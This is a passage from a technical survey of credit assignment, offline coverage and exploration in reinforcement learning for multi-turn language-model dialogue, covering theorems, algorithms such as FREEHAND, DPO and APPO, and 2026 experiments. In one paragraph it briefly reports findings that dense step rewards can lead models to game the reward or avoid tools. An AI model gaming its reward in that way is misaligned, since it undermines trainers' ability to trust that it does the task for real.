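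*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) identifies one reason, which it calls value flattening. All $T$ states in a response have the same target during training, the final score $G$. If the critic's predictions are $V_t$, with average $\bar V$, the squared error is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T(V_t-G)^2=T(\bar V-G)^2+\sum_{t=1}^T(V_t-\bar V)^2.$$

The second term penalizes any variation within the response. With unlimited data, the true values would still minimize the expected loss, but with only one ending per response, a nearly constant prediction fits well. The evidence comes from mathematics problems and a small artificial decision process, so it is uncertain how far it applies to dialogue.

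Critics are also less reliable when values are small. In the all-or-nothing version under the coin-toss policy, a critic with an error of 0.01 can't reliably tell a good reply from a bad one before the fifth turn, because the advantage is smaller than the error. *The Variance of Thought* suggests predicting the logarithm of the value instead, which in this example rises by 0.69 with every good reply, early or late. In theory, such critics will do best at long horizons, but this has not yet been confirmed.

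Whether to train a critic depends partly on the compute budget. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) finds that GRPO, which has no critic, can catch up with PPO if each update uses enough interactions, and that the number required grows with the horizon. In runs with agents that operate a computer terminal, generating interactions took about 80% of GRPO's estimated computing time. Training a critic was worthwhile at small compute budgets, but at large ones GRPO matched PPO with less compute.

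### Asking a judge

A judge, usually a language model, can score each turn directly. These scores may vary little when the judge scores the same turn again, even when many turns remain. But the judge's bias can be any size, and collecting more scores doesn't reduce it. A judge that sees only the transcript so far also has to predict the rest of the conversation, which is harder early on.

*Sotopia-RL* (2025), which trains models on social role-play, gives the judge the whole dialogue and has it score each utterance by its contribution to the outcome. A reward model then learns to predict these scores from the history up to each utterance. Because the judge sees how the dialogue ended, it may give a reply a high score when the reply only worked by luck, for example because the user happened to be forgiving. Training the reward model averages over similar histories, which should remove some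 of that luck.

*SAVOIR* (2026) divides credit among the utterances in a social dialogue by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. An utterance's Shapley value is the average change in the outcome from adding it to the conversation, taken over every order in which the utterances could be added. If a missing utterance counts as a bad one, each of the ten utterances in a perfect all-or-nothing conversation would get a credit of 0.1. By contrast, their advantages under the coin-toss policy run from 1/1,024 for the first to 1/2 for the last.

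### Why the advantage works as a reward

A turn-level signal can be accurate and still lead to the wrong policy when a learner adds it up over a conversation. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$ is safe to use as a reward, because every policy $\pi$ then has the value

$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

The proof starts by writing the advantage as an expected reward plus a change in value:

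$$A_h^\mu(s_h,y_h)=\mathbb E\big[r_h+V_{h+1}^\mu(s_{h+1})-V_h^\mu(s_h)\,\big|\,s_h,y_h\big],\qquad V_{H+1}^\mu=0.$$

Now add this up over the turns and average over the conversations that $\pi$ produces. Each value from the second turn onward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H A_h^\mu(s_h,y_h)\Big]=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H r_h\Big]-\mathbb E\big[V_1^\mu(s_1)\big]=J(\pi)-J(\mu).$$

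This is the performance-difference identity. The first user message doesn't depend on the policy, so $J(\mu)$ is the same for every $\pi$, and the policy that maximizes total advantage also maximizes the true reward. In the all-or-nothing version, the ten advantages of a perfect conversation are 1/1,024, 1/512 and so on up to 1/2. They add up to 1,023/1,024, the difference between the perfect score of 1 and the coin-toss policy's expected score of 1/1,024.

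The Q-function has no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues prove this with a two-step example, which can be restated as a dialogue. At the first turn the assistant either asks a question or answers immediately, and neither choice earns a reward. At the second turn it replies well or badly. After a question, a good reply earns 1 and a bad one 0. After an immediate answer, a good reply earns 2/3 and a bad one 1/2. The policy $\mu$ asks the question at the first turn, and it replies badly at the second turn whichever choice came first.

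| Conversation | True reward | Sum of advantages | Sum of Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, then reply well | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Ask, then reply badly | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Answer at once, then reply well | 2/3 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 |
| Answer at once, then reply badly | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 |

A learner that maximizes the sum of Q-values answers immediately and loses 1/3. The first Q-value already includes the reward that $\mu$ would get at the second turn, and the second Q-value counts that turn again. The sum therefore gives the learner extra reward for reaching transcripts where $\mu$ does well. The problem arises only when the learner adds Q-values across turns. Among replies to the same transcript, the Q-value and the advantage differ by a constant, so they rank the replies the same way.

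A learner can misuse advantages by choosing the reply with the largest one at each turn. In the same example, this also leads to the immediate answer, since 1/2 is greater than 0. The theorem applies only to a learner that maximizes the total over the conversation.

A valid reward may also help little. If $\mu$ gives a bad reply at every turn of the all-or-nothing version, all advantages are zero until a tenth good reply completes a perfect conversation, so the signal is as sparse as the outcome.

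Jia and colleagues also allow for an imperfect estimate. If the estimated advantages have a root-mean-square error of $e$ and the learner maximizes their total exactly, it loses at most $2He\sqrt{C}$ compared with the best policy. (The paper defines its error term as a mean square, but the formula holds for the root.) $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy visits some pair of state and reply more often than the pair appears in the data. With coin-toss data, $C$ is 2 in the sum version, and guaranteeing a loss of at most half a point requires an error below 0.018. In the all-or-nothing version, $C$ is 1,024, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.05 requires an error below 0.00008.

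### Three experiments with turn credit

Three studies from 2026 put turn credit into practice. None of them proves that its way of assigning credit leads to a good policy.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, study dialogue. A language model plays the user in scenarios such as comforting someone in distress or holding a boundary under pressure. After each reply it updates two numbers between 0 and 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the user's relationship with the assistant. The final numbers determine the outcome score. The turn reward $r_h$ is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship, divided by 100. Training adds this to GRPO's credit $A$ for the whole conversation:

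$$A_h=A+15\,(r_h-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the conversation's average turn reward. If three turns have rewards of 0.06, 0 and 0.03, the adjustments are +0.45, −0.45 and 0. They shift credit between turns without changing the average.

Training with the full method on 2,009 scenarios raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from −22.4 to +22.4 on 213 held-out scenarios. On this scale, 100 means a realistic good outcome and −100 means a clear failure. The model reached −4.9 with outcome credit alone and +10.0 with turn rewards but no centering. With a simulator not used in training, the full method scored +16.6.

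This is strong evidence that turn credit helps in this environment. But the turn rewards track the same two numbers that determine the final score, and real users don't provide those numbers. People's judgments in more than 4,000 comparisons largely agreed with the simulator's ranking (a rank correlation of 0.82), but the comparisons covered 15 existing models rather than the trained ones. The formula also credits only the immediate change, so a question that briefly annoys the user but helps three turns later loses credit relative to the other turns.

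In *TCPO*, Liao, Chen and Tang (2026) study mathematics, coding and AppWorld (a simulated environment of apps), using tasks where a program scores every turn. They argue that such a score measures how good the current answer is, while credit should measure what the turn contributed. If an answer scores 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.6 again, crediting each turn with the change in score gives the third turn +0.4 for repairing the damage done by the second. TCPO instead compares each score with the best earlier one, so the third turn gets no credit.

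TCPO then adds two corrections for turns that bring no immediate improvement. The first, hindsight credit, compares the best later score with what other attempts achieved from the same turn number. The second applies to the replies that were least probable under the model. For each of these, TCPO samples eight alternative replies to the same transcript and compares their scores. The table gives the share of MATH-500 benchmark problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

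| Credit for each turn | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One reward for the whole attempt | 56.6% |
| Raw score of the turn | 59.0% |
| Difference from the previous score | 59.8% |
| Comparison with the best score so far | 62.2% |
| The same, with hindsight credit | 63.4% |
| Full method | 65.2% |

Replacing the most surprising turns with random ones removed the last gain. But these attempts had only three turns each. The evaluation also counts a problem as solved if any turn is correct. This suits a method that uses the best score so far, but in a dialogue the bad turns affect the user too.

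The third study, *Coverage, Not Targeting* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), seems to support the opposite conclusion. They train a customer service agent that looks up and changes orders in a shop's database, so the task is tool use, although it includes a simulated user. For each random seed, they collect one batch of interactions and train every variant on it for a single policy update. They then measure the share of required database changes the agent gets right on new tasks.

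| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only | 0.484 |
| Graded outcome, spread over all turns | 0.563 |
| Graded outcome, on the turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Graded outcome, on random turns | 0.513 |

Concentrating credit on the turns that made progress did as much harm as concentrating it on random turns. In 98% of interactions, all visible progress came at a single turn, when the agent wrote to the database. Success also required earlier lookups, for a total of five to eight tool calls. On a second benchmark, across 20 seeds and with total credit held fixed, putting all the credit on one turn lowered the success rate by 4.8 percentage points compared with spreading it over every turn. Spreading it over all the tool calls caused no loss.

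This result is consistent with the advantage theorem. Looking up an order changes nothing in the database, so it gets no credit for progress, but it has a positive advantage because the agent can't change an order it hasn't found. When Zhou and colleagues gave each turn credit for all the progress from then on, the agent did about as well as with even spreading. The experiment therefore shows that immediate progress is a poor measure of credit. It leaves open whether good estimates of the advantage would beat even spreading, and it covers only the first update. The effects are also small compared with the noise. Retesting the same trained models changed one seed's score by 0.159, so all the main comparisons use shared batches.

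### Whether outcome labels are enough

Jia and colleagues conclude from their bound that outcome labels are statistically no harder to learn from than turn labels, up to powers of $H$. They suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. Outcome labels may also be more trustworthy. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that learned step scorers can be biased, badly calibrated and open to gaming, whereas a reliable check of the final answer is hard to exploit. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in their survey of research agents, *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, that dense step rewards can lead models to game the reward or avoid tools. They consider designs built around the outcome more stable.

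Making the outcome label slightly more detailed may be an easier alternative to scoring individual turns. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a final score with three levels kept 96% of the graded score's advantage over a simple success-or-failure label.

Models can also learn something about individual steps from outcomes alone. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards models only for judging correctly whether an attempt succeeded. On agent tasks, this raised their accuracy at locating the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The gains were smaller than in mathematics because an agent can fail by leaving something out, without taking any clearly wrong step. A dialogue can fail in the same way if the assistant never asks a necessary question.

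Turn labels are useful because an outcome label doesn't show which turns were responsible for the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, gives an example in which one wrong tool call at turn 3 causes dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty. Jia and colleagues' result assumes that the outcome is a sum of turn rewards, and even then their "up to powers of $H$" includes the extra data that Ren proves unavoidable. For all-or-nothing outcomes, the amount of data needed is exponential, and no way of dividing the label among the turns can recover information missing from it.

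*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines an intermediate setting in which the learner sees whether each $k$-th step was valid. In the all-or-nothing version, labels on five of the ten turns would reveal the right replies on those turns. A learner that can hold new conversations would then have to guess only the other five replies, and would complete a perfect conversation about once in 32 attempts instead of once in 1,024.

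A developer can also use turn scores without trusting them completely. Potential-based shaping starts with any function $\Phi$ that scores a transcript, such as a critic or a judge, and gives each turn the reward

$$r_h+\Phi(s_{h+1})-\Phi(s_h),$$

with $\Phi$ set to zero once the conversation ends. The scores cancel in the sum, just as the values do in the proof above, so the total is the true outcome minus $\Phi(s_1)$. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition under which turn rewards preserve the best behavior, and potential-based shaping meets it. A judge who overrates a transcript may slow learning down, but the best policy stays the same. The method still needs a trustworthy outcome label for every conversation, and it protects only a learner that maximizes the full sum.

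Both kinds of label still require suitable data, because Jia and colleagues' bound also depends on the per-turn coverage coefficient $C_{sa}$. This coefficient can grow exponentially with the horizon when the state is the whole transcript.

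## How well logged conversations must cover the target policy

A log of past conversations can help train a new policy only if it contains enough conversations like those the new policy would have. Theorists measure this coverage either turn by turn or over whole conversations, and two results from 2023 and 2025 seem to conflict on which measure matters. The apparent conflict depends on how the logging policy chose its replies. Neither result is very reassuring for dialogue, because the two measures are the same when the state is the whole transcript.

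### Per-turn and per-conversation coverage

Let $\mu$ be the behavior policy that produced the log and $\pi$ the policy the developer would like to match. Write $d_h^\pi(s,y)$ for the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ at turn $h$ and gives reply $y$. The two coefficients are

$$C_{sa}(\pi)=\max_h\,\sup_{s,y}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,y)}{d_h^\mu(s,y)},\qquad C_{traj}(\pi)=\sup_\tau\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}.$$

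Suppose a fair coin toss decided each logged reply in the ten-turn example, and the target policy always gives the good reply. If the state is the turn number, the target gives the good reply at each turn twice as often as the log does, so $C_{sa}$ is 2. A conversation with ten good replies is 1,024 times as likely under the target, so $C_{traj}$ is 1,024. The per-turn coefficient $C_{sa}$ never exceeds the per-conversation coefficient $C_{traj}$, because each per-turn ratio is an average of the per-conversation ratios over all the logged conversations that pass through that state and reply.

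Either coefficient can describe one target policy or the worst policy in a whole class, and the two values can differ greatly. If the logging assistant gives the good reply 90% of the time and the bad one otherwise, $C_{sa}$ is about 1.1 for a policy that always gives the good reply and 10 for one that always gives the bad reply. If a learner might end up with either policy, its guarantee must cover both.

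Offline learning still needs coverage when every turn is scored. Jia and colleagues cite a general lower bound for offline learning of order $C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ conversations, where $C_{sa}$ is the coverage coefficient for the best policy.

### Planning for the least favorable reward

Pessimism is the standard way to avoid depending on the worst policy in the class. As with the candidate user models earlier, the learner chooses the policy with the best worst-case value, now taken over the reward functions that fit the data. Suppose the plausible rewards put one policy's advantage over the log between 0.5 and 0.7, and another's between 0.1 and 1.5. A learner that compares the midpoints, 0.6 and 0.8, chooses the second policy, while a pessimistic learner compares the lower ends, 0.5 and 0.1, and chooses the first.

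Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to comparisons of whole conversations. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, has three steps:

1. Find the reward function under which the observed choices are most likely.
2. Keep every candidate whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of that maximum. Call this set $\widehat{\mathcal R}$.
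3. Choose the policy that maximizes $\min_{r\in\widehat{\mathcal R}}\big(J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)\big)$.

The third step subtracts the value of the logged conversations because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Write $L(\pi)$ for the minimum in that step, and suppose $\widehat{\mathcal R}$ contains the true reward. Then $L(\pi)$ never overstates a policy's advantage over the log. Since the learned policy $\hat\pi$ has the largest $L$,

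$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)-J(\mu)-L(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi)-J(\mu)-L(\pi).$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which the least favorable plausible reward undervalues the target policy. No other policy appears in it, so it doesn't matter how poorly the log covers $\hat\pi$ or any other policy besides the target.

If users respond in a known way and the true reward is among the candidates, FREEHAND's guarantee after $n$ comparisons is

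$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim\kappa\,C_r\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the effective number of candidate rewards and $\kappa$ is the largest inverse slope of the sigmoid, which brings back the exponential cost of saturation. $C_r$ measures coverage through the candidates' mistakes. For each candidate, it divides the average error in the reward gap between a target conversation and a logged one by the root-mean-square error on logged pairs, and then takes the largest ratio. It is never more than $\sqrt{C_{traj}}$ and can be much smaller. If the target is the logging policy itself, $C_r$ is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the log.

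With total rewards capped at 1, a million candidates and $C_{traj}=1{,}024$, the bound requires about 180 million comparisons to guarantee a gap of 0.05, ignoring constants. If the learner must also learn how users respond, the bound gains a term for the user model's errors. The minimization over $\widehat{\mathcal R}$ is computationally hard in general.

### A log that reveals nothing

Zhan and colleagues' lower bounds seem to rule out any guarantee based on per-turn coverage alone. In the simplest version of their construction, a conversation has two turns, the state is the turn number, and the possible replies at each turn are A and B. Half the logged conversations are AB and half are BA. One candidate reward gives 1 for each A and 0 for each B, and the other does the reverse.

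Every logged conversation then has a total of 1 under both candidates, so either conversation in a comparison is equally likely to be preferred, and the learner can't tell which candidate is true. The best policy is AA under one candidate and BB under the other. Whatever policy the learner picks, its losses under the two candidates add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 under one of them, even with unlimited comparisons. Yet per-turn coverage is at most 2 for every policy, since each reply makes up half the log at each turn. Per-conversation coverage is infinite for AA and BB, because neither appears in the log.

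Scores for whole conversations would be just as useless here, but one conversation with a score for each turn would be enough to find the answer. Zhan and colleagues therefore describe their result as a separation between learning from comparisons of whole trajectories and ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

Another lower bound shows that per-conversation coverage can determine how much data is needed. Each logged conversation has A at every turn with probability $1/C$, and B at every turn otherwise. The reward is either $\tfrac12+x$ or $\tfrac12-x$ for the all-A conversation, and $\tfrac12$ for every other conversation. The learner has to determine the all-A reward from a fraction $1/C$ of its data, which takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons for large $C$. Unlike the AB/BA example, this one relies on a reward that isn't a sum over turns.

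Kang and Oh (2025) overstate these results in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* by treating them as proof that per-conversation coverage is essential for learning from logged comparisons. Jia and colleagues prove a guarantee for the same kind of feedback with per-turn coverage.

### Why invisible errors usually cancel

The proof has to rule out the danger that OPAC also faces, of errors in the fitted reward that cancel in the log but add up under a new policy. Let $f$ be the error at a turn and $f(\tau)$ its total over the conversation, with totals between $-1$ and 1. Jia and colleagues' Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma states that, up to logarithms,

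$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[f(\tau)^2\big]\;\lesssim\;H^3\,C_{sa}(\pi)\;\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(\tau)^2\big].$$

The argument has four steps:

1. Take a state that the log visits often. Given that state, the earlier and later parts of a logged conversation are independent. If their errors nearly always cancel, neither part can vary much. The state therefore nearly determines the total error so far, which we can call $\Phi(s)$.
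2. The error at a single turn must be close to $\Phi(s_{h+1})-\Phi(s_h)$. Otherwise, logged conversations passing through that turn would have a large total error.
3. Under the new policy these differences cancel from one turn to the next, and $\Phi$ is zero at the start and the end. Only the small discrepancies remain, and they grow at most linearly with $H$.
4. At each turn, the new policy reaches the exceptional states, where this reasoning fails, at most $C_{sa}$ times as often as the log does.

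So an error that can't be detected from the log has the same form as potential-based shaping, which doesn't change how policies rank. Squaring the linear growth in the third step gives $H^2$, and adding up the exceptional cases over all turns gives another factor of $H$. The constant in the published proof is 7,425, so for ten turns and $C_{sa}=2$ the lemma allows the squared error to grow by a factor of about 15 million. Ren's later inequality reduces that factor to 20.

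The first step fails for the AB/BA log. The last reply in that log is always the opposite of the one before, but the state doesn't record the earlier reply. The two parts of the conversation are therefore not independent given the state, and errors of $+1$ and $-1$ can cancel every time. The table compares the conditions of the two results.

| | Lower bound (AB/BA log) | Upper bound (the lemma) |
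|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Sum of turn rewards | Sum of turn rewards |
| Compared conversations | Both from the same distribution | Both from the same distribution |
| Per-turn coverage | At most 2 for every policy | Finite for every policy |
| Logged replies | Depend on an earlier reply missing from the state | Depend only on the state |

Only the last row distinguishes the two candidate rewards. If the logging policy had chosen between A and B by a separate coin toss at each turn, per-turn coverage would still be 2, but AA and BB would each make up a quarter of the log. The two rewards would then predict different choices in five of every eight comparisons.

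The choice between single-policy and all-policy coverage doesn't explain the disagreement either. In Jia and colleagues' main bound, the fitted reward's error is of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{C_{sa}/n}$. This bound requires coverage of every policy the learner might choose, because the learner fixes the reward before it optimizes. They also analyze a pessimistic version that keeps all plausible pairs of user model and reward. For conversation scores between 0 and 1, its loss is of the same order, but it requires coverage of only the best policy. Ren's bounds for OPAC also require coverage of only the best policy.

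A real log could easily resemble the AB/BA case, for example if a developer pooled conversations from two versions of an assistant, one that explains and then asks and one that asks and then explains. Each version's replies could depend only on the turn number, but the first reply would predict the second in the pooled log. Weaker correlations make learning slow instead of impossible. If the second reply repeated the first in 10% of conversations, AA and BB would each make up 5% of the log and $C_{traj}$ would be 20, while $C_{sa}$ would still be 2.

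### When the state is the transcript

Putting the whole transcript into the state repairs the lemma's assumption, since a logged reply can then depend on anything earlier in the conversation. It also removes the advantage of per-turn coverage. At the last turn, the state and the reply together are the complete conversation, so

$$\frac{d_H^\pi(s_H,y_H)}{d_H^\mu(s_H,y_H)}=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)}=\prod_{h=1}^H\frac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\mu(y_h\mid s_h)}.$$

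The user's probabilities cancel in the ratio, as they do in the KL divergence. The ratio at an earlier turn is a weighted average of the ratios of the conversations that continue from it, so it can't exceed the largest ratio at the last turn. Therefore $C_{sa}=C_{traj}$.

In the ten-turn example with coin-toss data, using the transcript instead of the turn number as the state raises $C_{sa}$ from 2 to 1,024. The earlier calculation, which used Ren's inequality and a million candidate rewards, then gives about 69 million conversations for an error of 0.05, up from about 130,000. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this effect for language models that treat each token as an action, where per-turn coverage "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability", their term for per-conversation coverage.

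A better log helps a great deal. If the logging assistant gives the good reply 90% of the time, coverage of the perfect policy is only 2.9 over ten turns, though it reaches 38,000 over 100. Pessimism also matters much more here than with short states, because a guarantee that requires all-policy coverage also depends on coverage of the policy that always gives the bad reply, which is 10 billion for the same ten-turn log.

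This growth isn't limited to the two-reply example. By Jensen's inequality, the average ratio over the new policy's conversations is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the new policy and the logging policy over whole conversations. Lang and colleagues showed that this divergence is the sum of the expected divergences at each turn. If the expected divergence is 0.1 per turn, $C_{traj}$ is therefore at least 2.7 over ten turns and at least 22,000 over 100.

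Zhan and colleagues also analyze comparisons between two replies to the same transcript, assuming, like Zhu and colleagues, that raters choose by the optimal Q-function. These comparisons can reduce saturation, but the log must still contain the transcripts that the best policy reaches. Only one in 512 coin-toss conversations reaches the tenth turn with all good replies, and the tenth reply is then good half the time, so the coverage factor is again 1,024.

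Replacing the transcript with a short summary brings coverage back down to 2 in the sum version. In the all-or-nothing version, coverage stays at 1,024 because the summary must still record whether the conversation is perfect so far, and conversations that are perfect so far are rare in the log. A language model reads the whole transcript when it replies, so even in the sum version, a log of its conversations may violate the lemma's assumption for any shorter state, as the AB/BA log did.

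### Coverage in feature space

A learner doesn't need to have seen every conversation if the reward depends on a few features that vary often in the log. For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues show that $C_r$ is at most a coefficient from Zhu and colleagues' analysis:

$$C_{lin}=\big\|\mathbb E_\pi[\phi(\tau)]-\mathbb E_\mu[\phi(\tau)]\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is, as before, the average of $uu^\top$ over the logged pairs. The coefficient measures how far the target's average features lie from the log's, relative to how much the logged pairs vary in that direction.

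In the sum version, a perfect conversation has five more good turns than the average coin-toss conversation, and the difference between two random conversations has a variance of 5. So $C_{lin}^2$ is $25/5=5$, or $H/2$ for a conversation of $H$ turns. Replacing 1,024 with 5 reduces the 180 million comparisons in the earlier calculation to about 870,000. Fewer comparisons are enough because the learner can predict the value of ten good turns even if it has never seen all ten in one conversation.

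Using few features does not by itself ensure good coverage. In the all-or-nothing version, a single feature that equals 1 for a perfect conversation and 0 otherwise describes the reward exactly. But it rarely varies in the log, so $C_{lin}^2$ is about 512. A developer therefore needs features that determine the reward and vary often between logged conversations.

When the log covers the reward's features, the learner still needs a model of the user. FREEHAND's simpler guarantee assumes that the learner already knows how users respond. Without that knowledge, planning can be exponentially hard even when the reward is visible at every turn. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) reviews problems in which every policy's Q-function is linear in known features and the log covers every direction in feature space. In these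 problems, estimating a policy's value can still require a number of samples exponential in the horizon.

Their own theorem is more encouraging, but it again requires the log to cover states and replies. If the log consists of complete conversations and covers every policy with coefficient $C$, about $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$ conversations are enough for $d$ features, regardless of the number of states. Isolated turns wouldn't be enough under the same assumptions, which is a good reason to store whole conversations. But when the state is the transcript, $C$ is at least 1,024 for coin-toss data, so the factor $C^4$ in the bound is at least about a trillion.

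### Staying close to the reference policy

If the log came from the reference policy, the KL penalty also bounds the coverage coefficient. When the penalized optimum has the form $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$, up to normalization, no conversation is more than $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as under the reference policy, where $R$ is the range of total rewards. The table gives the optimal policy's coverage coefficient in the sum version when the reference policy chooses by coin toss.

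| $\beta$ | Chance of a good reply | $C_{traj}$, 10 turns | $C_{traj}$, 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 45 | $3\times10^{16}$ |
| 0.5 | 88% | 290 | $4\times10^{24}$ |
| 0.144 | 99.9% | 1,010 | $10^{30}$ |

A penalty that allows a fixed amount of change per turn thus does not ensure good coverage in long conversations. To keep coverage at 45 over 100 turns, a policy that behaves the same way at every turn could give the good reply only 52% of the time. Keeping the policy this close to the reference works best when the reference is already good and needs only small changes.

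Direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, doesn't enforce even this limit. It minimizes the average over logged pairs of

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau_l)}\Big),$$

where $\tau_w$ is the preferred conversation, $\tau_l$ is the other one, and $\pi(\tau)$ is the product of the reply probabilities. Only the relative probability of the two conversations matters. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce A, B or C, and the log compares only A and B, which win equally often. A policy that gives A and B a probability of 1% each and C 98% has exactly the same loss as the reference policy. In the ten-turn example, 500 comparisons of coin-toss conversations leave about 385 of the 1,024 reply patterns unseen, and the loss doesn't determine how much total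 probability they should get.

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that offline methods like DPO need the log to cover every policy in order to reach the optimum. RLHF that samples replies from the current policy needs coverage only of policies within some KL distance of the reference, because the KL penalty, computed on those samples, keeps the policy near the reference. They propose a hybrid that keeps DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty computed on unlabeled replies sampled from the current policy.

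A policy can be poorly covered even when its KL divergence from the logging policy is small. For example, a policy that plays the perfect conversation 10% of the time and tosses coins otherwise has a divergence of only 0.37 from the coin-toss policy, but is about 100 times as likely to produce the perfect conversation. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with $\chi$PO, which replaces the logarithm $\log z$ of each probability ratio $z$ in DPO's loss with $z+\log z$. For a ratio of 100, this changes the value from 4.6 to 104.6. The change corresponds to a penalty on the $\chi^2$-divergence, which grows with the average ratio rather than the average logarithm. For the policy above, the average ratio is 11. $\chi$PO's guarantee requires the logs to cover only the policy it is compared with. For whole conversations, the average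 ratio can still be exponential in $H$, and for a perfect policy and a coin-toss log it is again 1,024.

Jia and colleagues prove a bound for multi-step DPO that depends on all-policy $C_{sa}$ instead of $C_{traj}$. The bound assumes a deterministic environment, but users don't respond deterministically. It also assumes that every policy in the class keeps $|\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau))|$ below $V/\beta$ for all conversations, where $V$ is the largest total reward. With $V=1$ and $\beta=0.144$, this caps every ratio at about 1,040, so the theorem assumes bounded per-conversation coverage. The improvement could be substantial for a robot whose physical states recur, but the two coefficients are equal when the state is the full transcript.

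### Pessimism without a confidence set

FREEHAND's main practical problem is its search for the worst reward in a set defined by the data. Kang and Oh's algorithm, APPO, turns this search into a game between the policy and a reward model. For the current policy $\pi$, the reward model minimizes

$$J_r(\pi)-J_r(\mu)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big|\big(r(\tau)-r(\tau')\big)-\big(\hat r(\tau)-\hat r(\tau')\big)\Big|,$$

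where $\hat r$ is the maximum-likelihood fit. It tries to make the policy look bad compared with the log, but it pays for disagreeing with $\hat r$ about the gaps between logged conversations. The policy update is then the same as OPAC's, and the two steps repeat. APPO represents the reward through a Q-function, so a neural network can carry out the minimization by gradient descent on logged data.

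The theorem requires $\lambda$ to exceed $C_{traj}$, and the number of labeled comparisons grows as $C_{traj}^2$. This matches FREEHAND, as Kang and Oh say, if both analyses measure coverage through reward errors. If coverage is measured by probability ratios, the number of comparisons FREEHAND needs grows only linearly in $C_{traj}$. APPO also needs on the order of $H^5/\varepsilon^4$ unlabeled conversations when the total reward per conversation is at most 1. For ten turns and a gap of $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 16 billion conversations, ignoring logarithmic factors.

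In practice APPO learns from far less data. Kang and Oh tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons of 25-step segments, labeled according to the true reward. APPO had the best average rank among five methods, narrowly ahead of a standard offline algorithm trained on a fitted reward. With 500 comparisons, APPO succeeded 64% of the time at pressing a button near a wall, while the standard algorithm almost always failed. On a sweeping task, APPO succeeded only 27% of the time, compared with 87% for the standard algorithm. These results support APPO as a workable algorithm, but they don't test its coverage condition, and physical states are much easier to revisit than transcripts.

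## Exploring over many turns

If the log contains no good conversations, the developer has to collect new ones. Sampling from the current model can take exponentially long to produce the first success, so theorists have designed algorithms that try conversations whose quality is still uncertain. These algorithms need only a moderate amount of data when the candidate policies lead to similar conversations, but the bounds on the amount needed still grow exponentially with the number of turns when the candidates include every possible policy.

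### Waiting for a lucky conversation

In the all-or-nothing version of the ten-turn example, choosing each reply by coin toss produces a perfect conversation once in 1,024 attempts on average. With 20 turns, the rate falls to about once in a million. Never repeating a failed pattern only halves the average number of attempts, to about 512 for ten turns and 524,000 for 20. Comparisons slow the search further because a perfect conversation beats an imperfect one only 73% of the time, so the learner needs about 20 comparisons to separate a single candidate from chance by two standard errors.

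No algorithm can avoid this search, because each failure rules out only one pattern. But in the sum version, every conversation gives evidence about all ten turns. Efficient exploration depends on having this kind of structure and choosing conversations that use it.

Common training methods don't make that choice deliberately. In online DPO, the current model generates two responses to a prompt, a rater picks the better one, and the developer refits the model to all the comparisons so far. Sampling provides some variety, but nothing steers the model toward responses of unknown quality. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration and proves that it can fail even with one turn and two possible replies. For some reference policies and a small KL penalty $\beta$, there is a constant probability that every policy from the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$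 rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best penalized reward. That is about 134,000 rounds at $\beta=0.01$ and 36 billion at $\beta=0.005$.

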